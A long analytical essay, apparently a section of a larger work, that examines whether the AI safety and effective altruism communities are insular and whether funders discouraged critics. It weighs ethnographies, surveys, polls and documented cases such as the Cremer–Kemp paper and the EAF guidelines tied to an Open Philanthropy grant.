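Shazeda Ahmed, a scholar of technology and society, and four colleagues at Princeton began studying AI safety in 2022, when Bankman-Fried was funding it. Ahmed said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that they started with the FTX Future Fund's grants to see who did this kind of work. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

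A notice for a talk at Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, lists the four sites where they watched this happen:

- Career advice and online forums. 80,000 Hours recommends problems that are important, tractable and neglected. Preventing an AI catastrophe did well on this test because so few people were working on it.
- Forecasting. Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive give newcomers a reason to hurry.
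- Research papers. Many appear on forums without peer review, and other members quickly build on them.
- Prize competitions. These pay people, including outsiders, to work on questions that the organisers have chosen.

Ahmed and colleagues say that these activities reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and decides to work on the risks from AI. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the forums. By then one community has influenced the student's career, reading and idea of good research.

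This account is plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to silence a critic. But medical students also get their textbooks, career advice and prizes from a single profession. Ahmed and colleagues studied only AI safety, so they can't show that it is more closed than other fields. Roytburg and Miller's figures provide some evidence that it is, since AI safety authors were better connected to each other than AI ethics authors were, but those figures cover only co-authorship.

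Belonging to the community is also a poor guide to what someone believes. Ahmed told Overthink that not everyone she interviewed was an effective altruist or a longtermist, and that she kept meeting people who wore the movement's merchandise but said they just liked the community. She also told Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that some computer science professors had used Future Fund money to get out of teaching for a term without looking into the ideas behind it.

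Other people seem to have hidden their ties to effective altruism. Ahmed said she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's link to the movement. She did not say how often they had seen this, but if it is common, outsiders will underestimate how much of the field depends on effective altruism.

A weakness of the study, which examines how a close-knit group produces knowledge, is that its own reviewers were also a fairly close-knit group. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Reviewers elsewhere had found some of the papers in the issue too negative or too sweeping.

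### Replies from people worried about AI

Kevin Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, cited the study but thought it would be hard to dismiss the community as insular. Frazier, who directs a centre on law and AI risk, pointed out that its members come from many countries and professions, and that some would lose money if governments restricted AI. But he was describing a much looser group, which included people who had merely raised similar doubts, and a small core could still supply the ideas for a group that large and varied.

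*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct for the field. It criticizes Ahmed and colleagues for describing the community without setting standards for its research, though an ethnography wouldn't usually be expected to set them. The paper accepts their concern that a tight-knit group could become an intellectual monoculture, and its code would require researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can check them.

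A more awkward problem is deciding who counts as an AI safety researcher. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes Ahmed and colleagues' view that practitioners generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events", and argues against drawing a sharp line between catastrophes and other harms. Anyone who identifies AI safety researchers by their fear of catastrophe will find that they share it because of how they were selected.

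Some researchers admit the insularity and defend it as efficient. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, said it was much easier to take someone he knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI.

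David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine learning conferences. They said they were too busy, didn't know how to write such papers, and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The last answer is the most worrying, because people who talk only to colleagues won't hear outsiders' objections. But Transformer also reports that until recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", so the researchers' isolation was not entirely their choice.

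Leading researchers have made similar criticisms. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is a set of interviews with experts that included a question about the community's mistakes. In the interviews, held between March 2023 and February 2024, some experts mentioned insularity and too little independent thought, and three thought the community was too close to the leading AI companies. The interviewer asked everyone to give their own view and avoid deferring to others, so the answers can't show how much they normally defer.

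Isolation may matter less now that AI safety has grown. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 conference paper, maps who works with whom in the field and finds that people with mixed credentials connect universities to companies.

Ahmed has become more concerned about the community's influence on people outside it. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she estimated that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the hundred most influential people in AI came from AI safety, and worried that readers would mistake their views for a consensus. Silva cites Ahmed and colleagues in arguing that AI companies wrote their rules for handling catastrophic risks internally, without consulting the public. These points concern legitimacy and don't show that anyone inside the field had trouble disagreeing.

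### Interviews with effective altruists

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) combines three separate interview studies, on neglected tropical diseases, on meat grown from animal cells, and on transhumanism and existential risk, so the team could compare AI safety with other fields. For the third study, Taillandier interviewed 46 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London between 2016 and 2021. The team later added 15 interviews on AI safety.

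In all three areas, effective altruists with little formal training challenged the experts. Specialists in neglected tropical diseases exclude malaria from the category because it gets more money than the others. Max Dalton, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, put it back in because it was still underfunded. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on tropical diseases. A scientist working on cultured meat was grateful for the movement's money but complained of "dogmatic thinking" and a lack of humility. One effective altruist told the researchers that the main advocates for the movement's causes were all self-taught, but thought they had largely made up for their lack of formal training.

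This confidence was therefore not limited to existential risk. But outsiders are easier to correct in global health, where other people collect data, than on human extinction, which nobody can study with a trial. In 2012, for example, Giving What We Can revised its estimate of what deworming achieves after reviewers found serious errors in the figures it had relied on.

Karnofsky at first advised against supporting Yudkowsky's institute, partly because few of the people who ought to know about AI endorsed it. He later changed his mind about AI. Taillandier and colleagues quote his later view that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the risks than Bostrom or the institute's staff. He may well have been right in 2016. But the people who have thought longest about a danger are mostly those who took it seriously from the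 start, so a funder who relies on them will hear less from people who considered the question and lost interest.

The interviews also contain plenty of disagreement. A researcher at Open Philanthropy described "a little bit of a disconnect" between the movement's leaders, who had become more interested in existential risk, and everyone else. A fellow at FHI hoped that longtermism was not a passing fad. A donor who gave mostly to malaria charities thought the expected values in longtermist arguments were "kind of like magic numbers".

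The 2019 EA Survey, run by Rethink Priorities, partly supports the idea of a disconnect between the movement's leaders and its ordinary members. Global poverty was still the most popular single cause, but the long-term future came first when respondents had to choose between a few broad categories. By then many ordinary members had moved in the same direction as their leaders.

Two of the interviews complicate the claim that funders set the orthodoxy. A graduate student in computer science had found the technical arguments about AI unconvincing and changed his mind only after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy about how to value people who might never exist. A computer science professor felt that perhaps he ought to work on AI safety, a concern he shared with Bostrom, but at the time he expected that if he did he would "stop getting funding" and be unable to support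 his students.

Taillandier and colleagues conclude that effective altruism is a contested practice without a single doctrine. Their quotations from confidential interviews show that people disagreed with the leaders, but not how many did or whether they would have said so in print.

### How unusual the field's values are

Cremer and Kemp object that few people share the techno-utopian outlook. They cite a 2009 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, in which 23.6% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their results. Total utilitarians are one kind of consequentialist, so their share must have been smaller.

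David Bourget and David Chalmers, who ran that survey, repeated it in 2020 and reported the results in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). They heard from 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers they invited. This time 30.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 32.1% towards deontology, which emphasises duties and rights, and 37% towards virtue ethics, which emphasises good character. The new survey covered a wider group and let people endorse more than one theory, so consequentialism had not necessarily become more popular.

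Effective altruists' moral views look very different. In the 2019 EA Survey, about 70% of respondents called themselves utilitarians, and roughly 10% preferred another form of consequentialism. The roughly 2,500 respondents were self-selected, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Philosophers are also divided about transhumanist ideas. About 27% of those who answered in 2020 thought someone would survive having their brain replaced by a digital copy, while 54% thought the person would die. About 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. This matters for Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ simulated lives, because those lives are worth something in themselves only if simulated people can have experiences.

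Cremer and Kemp are right that the leading texts start from a minority position in moral philosophy, but no position has majority support.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's thought experiment on the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as second, and one that kills everyone as worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who chose the latter difference thought extinction "uniquely bad", as Parfit did.

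| Who answered, and what they considered | Thought extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| British public, standard version | 23% |
| British public, zebras die instead of people | 44% |
| British public, people become sterile and nobody is killed | 47% |
| British public, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% |
| British public, survivors would go on to build a utopia | 77% |
| Effective altruists and people working on existential risk, standard version | 86% |

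The first and last rows are strong evidence that the field's values are unusual, although the last comes from a small group of volunteers. The middle rows suggest a reason. In the standard version, people seem to think mostly about the billions of deaths, and more people think about the lost future when the scenario involves no deaths.

In the utopian version, the public's answers come close to the specialists', so much of their disagreement may be about what the future will be like rather than what it would be worth. Someone who expects the next thousand years to resemble the last thousand can share Parfit's values and still not see the loss of the future as the worst part of extinction. This fits Cremer and Kemp's description of the approach as techno-utopian, but it suggests that optimism sets the field apart as much as utilitarianism does.

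Another set of experiments, *Population Ethical Intuitions* (2022) by Caviola and colleagues, tested views on total utilitarianism more directly. Like total utilitarians, and unlike many philosophers, participants thought it was good to create new happy people. But they also cared about average happiness, and thought it took more than one happy person to make up for one who suffers. Few of them would have done Bostrom's sum, though they did give possible people some weight.

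In *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (2024), Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people in the United States and China how high a priority preventing extinction should be. Participants wanted society to spend far more on it. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought the chance would have to be about 30% before prevention became the top priority. Under Bostrom's calculation, a chance of a tiny fraction of one per cent would be enough to make it the top priority.

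### Fear of AI

Recent polls suggest that the public has come to share the field's main worry. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told the pollster Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026). In mid-2025, YouGov had found 43% concerned that AI might end the human race. Concern has probably grown, but the two figures don't reliably measure how much, because a threat to survival is a broader idea than the end of the race.

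The wording of a question also affects how important a danger seems. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. People can worry about AI when a pollster brings it up and still rank other dangers higher.

More importantly, these polls do not measure longtermism. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Someone who cares only about the eight billion people alive today and a strong longtermist, who also counts the people who would never be born, would both tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. For the first, the expected loss is 80 million lives. The second adds another 10¹⁴, based on Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, which is more than a million times as many.

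They would disagree about other policies. The first might accept a small extra risk of extinction in return for ending malaria, whereas the second almost never would. The Quinnipiac question doesn't distinguish between them, but pollsters could do so by asking how much today's poor should give up to make the existence of distant generations slightly more likely.

The polls weaken the critics' charge that studying whether AI could kill everyone is an eccentric interest of a few philosophers, because most Americans now share the concern. But they don't answer the other version of the charge, since the 73% figure doesn't show public support for strong longtermism or for Bostrom's view that failing to reach technological maturity would be a catastrophe.

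### Whose judgment effective altruists trust

If a few leaders set the movement's opinions, members should report relying on those leaders. The most direct test is the survey *Deference on AI timelines* (2023). In October 2022, Sam Clarke and a colleague asked people on the movement's forums to name up to three others whose views they relied on most when judging how soon advanced AI would arrive. They got 91 replies.

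Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Karnofsky, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster then at OpenAI, came next. Karnofsky had relied on Cotra's report, so someone who trusted both was getting less independent advice than it seemed.

None of these people was an Oxford philosopher. On this question at least, influence had moved from Bostrom's institute to a funder's research staff and a few writers on AI. Relying on Cotra was reasonable because she had done some of the most detailed work available, and people in every field trust colleagues who have studied a question longer.

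The survey is too small to support much more than that. Anyone who saw the forum post could answer, so 91 readers with an interest in timelines may not resemble the rest of the movement. The question was also about dates, so the answers don't show where respondents got their ethics. Someone might borrow Cotra's forecast while rejecting longtermism, or work out their own forecast while taking their ethics entirely from MacAskill.

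When Rethink Priorities surveyed the community after FTX collapsed, 31% of respondents said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leadership. That is hard to reconcile with blind loyalty, though people can stop trusting a leader's judgment about a donor and still keep the opinions they learned from that leader. Surveys like this one also mostly miss people who have already left, including any who left because they disagreed.

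## First-hand accounts of pressure on critics

Most public evidence that anyone discouraged dissent comes from a few people who described what happened to them or what others had told them. Some of them named people and published documents, while others did neither.

### The reception of *Democratising Risk*

Cremer spent much of the December 2021 post announcing her paper with Kemp describing how people had treated them while they wrote it. The paper had reached its 28th version, and more than twenty people had reviewed it. The pair had chosen about half of these reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" because of the work.

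Cremer and her co-author had argued with colleagues about whether the paper should be published, whether it would upset the authors it criticised, and whether funders would refuse to support the pair and their institutes because of it. Some reviewers said that the techno-utopian approach did not exist or did not dominate the field, and that the community already welcomed criticism. According to Cremer, the same people then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders who shared that approach. Many of them were senior scholars, and they said in private that any critique of effective altruism's central figures could make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

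Cremer thanked many effective altruists who had judged the paper on its arguments and improved it. Others privately thanked the pair for writing what they would not have dared to write themselves, or agreed with the paper but asked not to be named. Cremer also reported that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. Nobody else can check this, and committed effective altruists may also have known the counterarguments best.

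Aaron Gertler, who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism for three years, replied a few days before starting a job at Open Philanthropy. He said he was writing late at night, in a rush, and giving only his personal views. He thought the senior scholars' fears were unfounded. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer worked, had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of Open Philanthropy grants, and he found it inconceivable that one paper would end that funding. Kemp's institute, CSER, did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it had no grant to lose. Gertler had also attended two of the movement's closed leaders' meetings and had spent a long time looking for a proven case of a funder punishing a critic, without finding one. He admitted that he was more trusting than most people and might have missed something.

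His point about CSER is a better answer to the charge that funders punish critics than to the charge that they choose grantees who share their views. An institute that has no grant can't lose one, but its staff may wonder why they never got one, and hoping for a first grant can also keep people quiet. Gertler said he did not know whether a difference in outlook explained the lack of grants.

Cremer agreed with much of this. She and Kemp had asked the senior scholars why they expected Open Philanthropy to punish critics, and had found their reasons unconvincing. Her own dealings with its staff suggested the opposite. She was worried because people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding had believed that critics would be punished, and had acted on that belief. She wrote that Open Philanthropy might behave perfectly well while researchers lower in the hierarchy did harm by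 assuming that it would not.

Critics can come under pressure even if everyone involved is reasonable. Suppose an institute gets £1 million a year from one funder, and its director thinks there is a 3% chance that a colleague's paper will end the grant. The expected loss is £30,000 a year, and people who had nothing to do with the paper might lose their jobs. If the paper is good, most of the benefit goes to the rest of the field. The director may therefore ask the colleague to drop it, even if the funder would have liked it. If every director does the same, nobody finds out how funders would have reacted.

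One commenter suggested a less flattering explanation through an invented story. In it, a new researcher at a charity evaluator attacks the organisation's whole approach, and the manager, who thinks the work is poor but does not want to say so, blames the funders. Another commenter called the story a thinly veiled character assassination, and the first commenter offered no evidence that anything similar had happened to Cremer. Still, funding can be a convenient excuse, and only the senior scholars know whether it was their real reason.

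Cremer, who posts as CarlaZoeC, later gave slightly different numbers, about 30 commenters and "version 26 or something". She also said someone had told her the paper would damage an institution. After it came out, though, she said effective altruists had "so far been kind towards me", and some funders publicly reassured critics. After FTX collapsed, she complained that people in the movement kept accusing her of arguing in bad faith. She still refused to name anyone, because she wanted the debate to be about incentives, not individuals.

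### Cremer's warning in 2020

Cremer had described similar pressures a year earlier in *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* (2020), an essay based on her experience of the movement since 2015. She argued that effective altruists like to work with people who share their values because it saves time, but that this gradually makes it harder for them to notice mistakes.

According to her, leaders fund and hire people who think as they do, and some move between funders and the groups they fund. The movement also prizes intelligence, so someone who questions a leader's basic assumptions risks looking slow, while a small technical objection carries no such risk and may even impress people. People who feel out of place leave or never join, so those who remain agree with each other even more. Selection and the fear of losing status can produce this pattern without bad intentions,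 and both could persist even if the movement had many independent funders.

Cremer offered this as her own impression and said she did not know how strong the effect was. Other members, whom she did not name, had told her that they shared her worries but kept quiet because "they fear losing respect or funding". Her observation about the term "value-aligned" is easier to check. The movement's organisations often used it to describe people they wanted to attract, but she found no concise public definition, so applicants would struggle to know which disagreements might count against them.

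The replies to Cremer were mostly friendly. One commenter went through her complaints one by one and accepted several, including that members deferred too much to leaders and too readily trusted their peers' amateur research. But the commenter thought people would inevitably move between funders and grantees in a field with so few experts. Another thought effective altruism was far better at airing disagreement than almost any other movement. Cremer replied that she considered these habits normal but harmful to a movement with such large ambitions.

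This reception counts somewhat against her thesis, since she published a fundamental criticism under her own name and people took it seriously. But *Democratising Risk* was a bigger test, because it criticised leading scholars' work in detail and its authors' employers had more to lose.

### The guidelines and the million-dollar grant

The best-documented case involves pessimism about the future. Knutsson (2019) was a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University and a longtime insider. He had worked at GiveWell when it had four employees, and later at the Foundational Research Institute, part of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). EAF tries to prevent "s-risks", risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

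In July 2019 Stefan Torges, who jointly ran EAF, sent Knutsson two unpublished sets of guidelines for writing about the long-term future, one written by EAF and the other by Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy. The same month, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million, and Beckstead was one of the two grant investigators.

Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, worried about readers who might come to hold three beliefs at once:

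- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- People should do whatever seems best from their own point of view, even if it violates common sense and most others object.
- People should take their ideas literally and act on them.

Someone who believed all three might try to bring about human extinction. EAF already discouraged the second belief and considered the third a core idea of effective altruism, so it asked writers to do less to promote the first. It recommended discussing practical ways to reduce suffering "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". EAF meant the advice to cover everything from social media to scholarly publications, and it suggested opposing works to cite, including Beckstead's thesis. But it told writers not to lie, and to choose honesty over cooperation if the two conflicted.

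In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked people writing about existential risk, in return, to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a future full of suffering. He also asked them to point out which of their assumptions a suffering-focused reader might reject, and to consider asking EAF for comments on important texts. Its endorsers included Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours, Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord.

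A commenter on EAF's annual report thought this was an uneven trade. The commenter argued that most longtermists already believe astronomical suffering would be terrible, so they give up little by mentioning it, while suffering-focused writers had to present the best arguments against their own values and tone down their arguments against the rival view. Jonas Vollmer, who co-wrote EAF's guidelines, replied that both documents asked people to discuss moral uncertainty and the other side's concerns, and that most of the feedback had been positive. The commenter then accepted that the arrangement might be fair.

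Knutsson thought it was corrupting. He wrote that EAF had essentially told him he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. Torges also asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of *The World Destruction Argument*, which a journal had already accepted. Critics of negative utilitarianism, which says we should minimise suffering, often object that it would justify destroying the world. In the paper, Knutsson answers that traditional utilitarianism faces a similar objection, since it would justify killing everyone if happier beings took our place. He refused to change anything, and Torges dropped the matter.

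Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the whole reason for the guidelines, because if pessimism might inspire a killer, so might a belief that the far future matters more than anything else. The point is fair, but Beckstead's document did warn existential-risk writers that naive versions of consequentialism could lead to harm.

In emails that Knutsson published, he asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, and it replied that it had nothing to add to its page about the grant. In another exchange he published, Torges said he could not share more and later that EAF did not want to discuss the issue. Knutsson paraphrased both sets of replies because he did not have permission to quote them.

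The grant page is more informative than the emails. On it, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had "felt ambivalent" about the work of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), and that a major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to emphasise aims that people with different values share. In its report for 2019, EAF said it had developed the guidelines with Beckstead and expected them to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, giving the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. EAF also published the guidelines and listed not doing so sooner among its mistakes.

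These statements connect the money to a change in how people would write, even if nobody made the guidelines a formal condition. No other account of pressure has such strong documentary evidence. The arrangement looks like a bargain between two organisations over how to discuss ideas that belonged to neither of them, and some philosophers who held those ideas, such as Knutsson, had not agreed to it. The evidence doesn't show retaliation, because nobody took a grant or a job away from Knutsson, and he himself asked EAF to remove him from its institute's website. Nor is "selection" quite the right word, since the funder openly wanted its grantees to change their approach.

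The documents deserve more weight than Knutsson's suspicions about motives. He published his essay without asking the people in it for comment, and had to correct an unrelated accusation because he had misread a message. He had also lost access to the July version of EAF's guidelines, and thought the September version he quoted might be milder.

Knutsson also criticised reading lists, which are easier to check. A syllabus by the Centre for Effective Altruism listed seven texts on existential risk and the far future, three by its own trustees and two by Bostrom. According to Knutsson, six of the texts broadly agreed on the ethics, and the seventh, a survey by Greaves, left out pessimists such as the philosopher David Benatar. Students who rely on a list like this may never learn that there is a serious alternative to the orthodoxy, though the list doesn't stop anyone from criticising it.

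### Torres's claims of censorship

Torres claimed to have spent months collecting reports of censorship from people across effective altruism. Gertler thought the resulting article contained remarkably little. By his count, its section on people the movement had "canceled" described only one actual incident, in which a moderator deleted a Facebook post in 2013.

Gertler, a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, knew more about this incident and thought Torres had left out important context. Gertler said that an employee of the centre had called the post's writer, but as a friend who wanted to talk about the ideas in it, and that the moderator now considered the deletion a mistake. This defence is secondhand, but even without it, one deleted post is weak evidence of a pattern.

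Cremer's comments give some support to a milder version of Torres's complaint. She said nobody had told her not to write with Torres, but by early 2021 she had realised that many effective altruists would discount an argument if Torres's name was on it. This was one reason she and Kemp decided not to have Torres as a co-author, along with their different aims and Torres's decision to publish much of the early draft separately. No funder seems to have been involved in the decision about co-authorship.

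### *Doing EA Better*

In January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed, an anonymous group calling itself ConcernedEAs published *Doing EA Better*, a very long critique of the effective altruism movement. One of the parts it later reposted separately, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, argues that effective altruists welcome "shallow" critiques but resist "deep" ones. A shallow critique might be that an intervention deserves a rating 12% higher. A deep one suggests that the movement's basic approach is wrong, criticises its leaders, or comes from a different political outlook.

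ConcernedEAs wrote anonymously mainly because of funding. The group thought funders were sincere when they promised to be open to critics, but it saw few deep critiques among funded projects and noticed that most grantmakers had similar backgrounds and opinions. Its members had also seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the researchers were not "value-aligned" enough, and wondered what those grantmakers said in private. Another repost, *What actually is "value-alignment"?*, argues that people usually use the term to mean agreement with the movement's orthodox views, and rarely to mean a commitment to doing good.

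ConcernedEAs gave no names or dates for these observations, so the grantmakers could not respond to them. It was more specific about an entry in a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism. The essay warned about the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career, and the essay won nothing. Readers downvoted a related comment giving reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, and the commenter eventually deleted it. FTX's collapse soon proved these critics right. This is good evidence that the movement could ignore an important warning, but not that anyone would have punished the essay's author.

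Several commenters were unconvinced. One objected that the group treated every rejected critique as proof of closed minds, when some are simply bad, and suspected that it mostly wanted the movement to become more left-wing. Another critic who had used a pseudonym said that spreading funding among more donors would not have changed the decision to use one. This person said critics may use pseudonyms because they rightly fear retaliation, because they wrongly fear it, or because effective altruists take anonymous criticism unusually seriously.

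*Doing EA Better* is only partly independent of the earlier accounts. It cites Cremer and Kemp's experience as evidence and borrows many of Cremer's proposed reforms. But it adds that the dispute over their paper caused serious conflict within CSER for much of 2021. This suggests at least one member of the group that wrote it had heard about the conflict from inside the institute, though the group can't easily prove this because it is anonymous.

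### Critics who think funders underestimate AI

More recent complaints have come from people in and around the rationalist movement, some of whom think the main funders are not worried enough about AI. One commenter on LessWrong argued that Open Philanthropy's technical grants relied on using AI to help make later systems safe, and that the methods involved would fail on a superintelligence. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, thought Open Philanthropy's overall effect was bad, even allowing for the limits Good Ventures placed on it.

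These are complaints about selection, and neither describes a critic losing a grant for speaking out. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, is also a prominent counterexample. Open Philanthropy supported it in February 2019 and later recommended another $7.7 million for it, although Yudkowsky was one of the most pessimistic people in the field. Pessimism therefore did not automatically rule out an applicant. But the $7.7 million grant came before Yudkowsky's public campaign to halt AI development, so it is weak evidence of how the funder treated pessimists later.

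Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy invited policy groups working on catastrophic risks from AI to apply for money, saying that millions of dollars were available but few projects were good enough. In a discussion in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a commenter suggested that people stop using the phrase "Open Philanthropy is funding X". Good Ventures used to accept almost every grant that Open Philanthropy recommended, the commenter wrote, so Open Philanthropy's decisions showed what its staff thought. If that has changed, rejected applicants can't tell whether the staff disliked their project or expected the donors to dislike it. Grantmakers could then be censoring their own recommendations, just as the senior scholars tried to hold back Cremer and Kemp.

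Cremer and Kemp thought the funders' favourites gave AI too much attention, while these critics think the funders don't take it seriously enough. Any dominant funder would probably attract complaints from both sides, whatever it believed, so the complaints are better evidence that people depend on the funder than that its judgment is wrong.

### Which kind of pressure the accounts describe

| Account | Closest description | Best evidence | What is missing |
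|---|---|---|---|
| Cremer and Kemp, 2021 | Anticipatory self-censorship | A signed account of private conversations | The senior scholars' names and their side of the story |
| Cremer, 2020 | Selection and fear of losing status | Five years in the movement | Any measure of how common it was |
| Knutsson, 2019 | A bargain over what to emphasise | Both guidelines, the grant page and EAF's report | Whether the grant depended on the guidelines |
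| Torres | Censorship by moderators | One deleted post from 2013 | Evidence of a pattern |
| *Doing EA Better*, 2023 | Anticipatory self-censorship and selection | The authors' decision to stay anonymous | Names, dates and rejected applications |
| Critics worried about AI | Selection | Their assessment of the grants | A comparison with equally good rejected projects |

None of these accounts documents a funder withdrawing money because someone criticised it. How much this absence matters depends on how often such cases would become public. If each real case had a one-in-five chance of becoming public with convincing evidence, the chance that none had surfaced would be about 33% with five cases and about 1% with twenty. The lack of a proven case is therefore good evidence against routine retaliation, but weak evidence against a few isolated instances.

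A lack of known cases in which funders punished critics is hardly any evidence against self-censorship, because a funder cannot punish someone for a paper that never appears. The senior scholars who tried to stop *Democratising Risk* could tell us more than anyone else by saying, even anonymously, whether a funder had ever given them a reason to be afraid.

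## What funders and institutions did about criticism

The senior scholars who tried to stop *Democratising Risk* said they feared how funders would react. Several funders soon responded publicly in the comments under Cremer and Kemp's announcement of the paper.

### Promises in the comments

MacAskill, who had only skimmed the paper, wrote that it pained him to hear how much time and energy the pair had lost. He said he was excited to fund critical work on effective altruism and longtermism, and invited anyone seeking funding for it to email him. A grantmaker whom other commenters called Nick, almost certainly Beckstead, wrote that criticism like this "wouldn't count as a black mark" in any funding decision he made. Someone from Open Philanthropy said they were glad the paper had come out, and that whoever had told the pair that funders would be upset "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy".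 The head of EA Funds, which distributes money from smaller donors, also offered to pay for critiques.

These promises concern direct retaliation, but they could also reduce self-censorship if nervous directors read and believe them. Because they are public, a critic who later lost a grant could quote them. But grantmakers can only promise how they will behave, and they change jobs, so a rule in an organisation's published grant policy would have lasted longer. Beckstead had left Open Philanthropy the month before. Less than eleven months later, he, MacAskill, Aschenbrenner and other colleagues resigned from the FTX Future Fund in a joint letter.

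Funders also have to turn down bad work, and a critic's work may be bad. Rubi, who had attacked the paper's arguments, thought that people who consistently argue badly should eventually lose their funding. Rubi also thought funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that could do harm. Another commenter called this "a huge and dictatorial responsibility". A third said funders should never require applicants to agree with their views. Someone replied that a Christian grantmaker can surely ask applicants to agree with the Bible.

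The comparison suits a charity that exists to spread a belief, but it suits research less well. A funder that wants to know the likelihood of a catastrophe learns little from people it chose because they share its estimate. Rubi admitted that people who hold the dominant view find it hard to tell a wrong criticism from one that only looks wrong to them.

In a reply to the anonymous *Doing EA Better*, collected in *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky wrote that funders must judge applicants without creating perverse incentives, and pointed to an earlier explanation of how he tried to do so. His rule was that a public statement could improve his opinion of someone, but a mistaken one should not leave them worse off than if they had said nothing, unless it was misleading or did tangible harm.

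The rule prevents retaliation, but critics can still lose out on grants to researchers whose work the funder prefers. Suppose two equally good researchers compete for the last grant in a round. One has published an essay that the funder found insightful, and the other a critique that the funder found mistaken. The essay counts in its author's favour and the critique counts for nothing, so the first researcher gets the grant. The funder has kept its word, but its grantees as a group now agree with it slightly more.

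A year after the promises, people were still holding back criticism. *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles*, a forum post from January 2023, encourages openness. Its writer was somewhat surprised by reports of suppressed criticism, but was also unusually safe. The writer was an experienced software engineer who had joined the field in mid-career and expected that offending every employer and funder would at worst mean leaving it. A young philosopher near the end of a two-year contract has fewer alternatives, even with a funder's promise.

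### Prizes for critics

Some funders also paid for criticism. The Criticism and Red Teaming Contest of 2022 awarded $120,000 to 31 of its 341 entries, apparently including the $100,000 that an FTX regrant had provided for critical essays. (A "red team" attacks its own side's plans to find their weaknesses.) The top prizes went to work on how GiveWell models the cost-effectiveness of charities and to Jennifer Lin's sceptical review of Cotra's *Biological Anchors*. The judges were thus willing to reward criticism of a major funder's research that had influenced the movement's beliefs about AI.

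The prizes were too small to outweigh a serious fear for one's career. The prize money averaged about $350 per entry. A researcher who saw a 1% chance of losing a $60,000-a-year job over a critique would face an expected loss of $600 in the first year alone. People already willing to speak would enter such a contest, but frightened people would need a large chance of winning or a good pseudonym.

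This is part of the complaint that contests reward safe criticism. ConcernedEAs had made a similar complaint that the movement prefers shallow critiques. When a reader asked the group for examples of deep critiques that fear had prevented, it answered that there are few to point to because such critiques never appear. That is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test. A list of rejected entries with the judges' scores would show whether deep critiques did worse than shallow ones of similar quality.

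The FTX Future Fund measured disagreement more directly, by offering prizes for essays that changed its published probabilities. One of these was a 15% chance that humanity would lose its future to uncontrolled AI, assuming someone builds artificial general intelligence by 2070. To win a large prize on this question, an essay had to move the estimate below 7% or above 35%.

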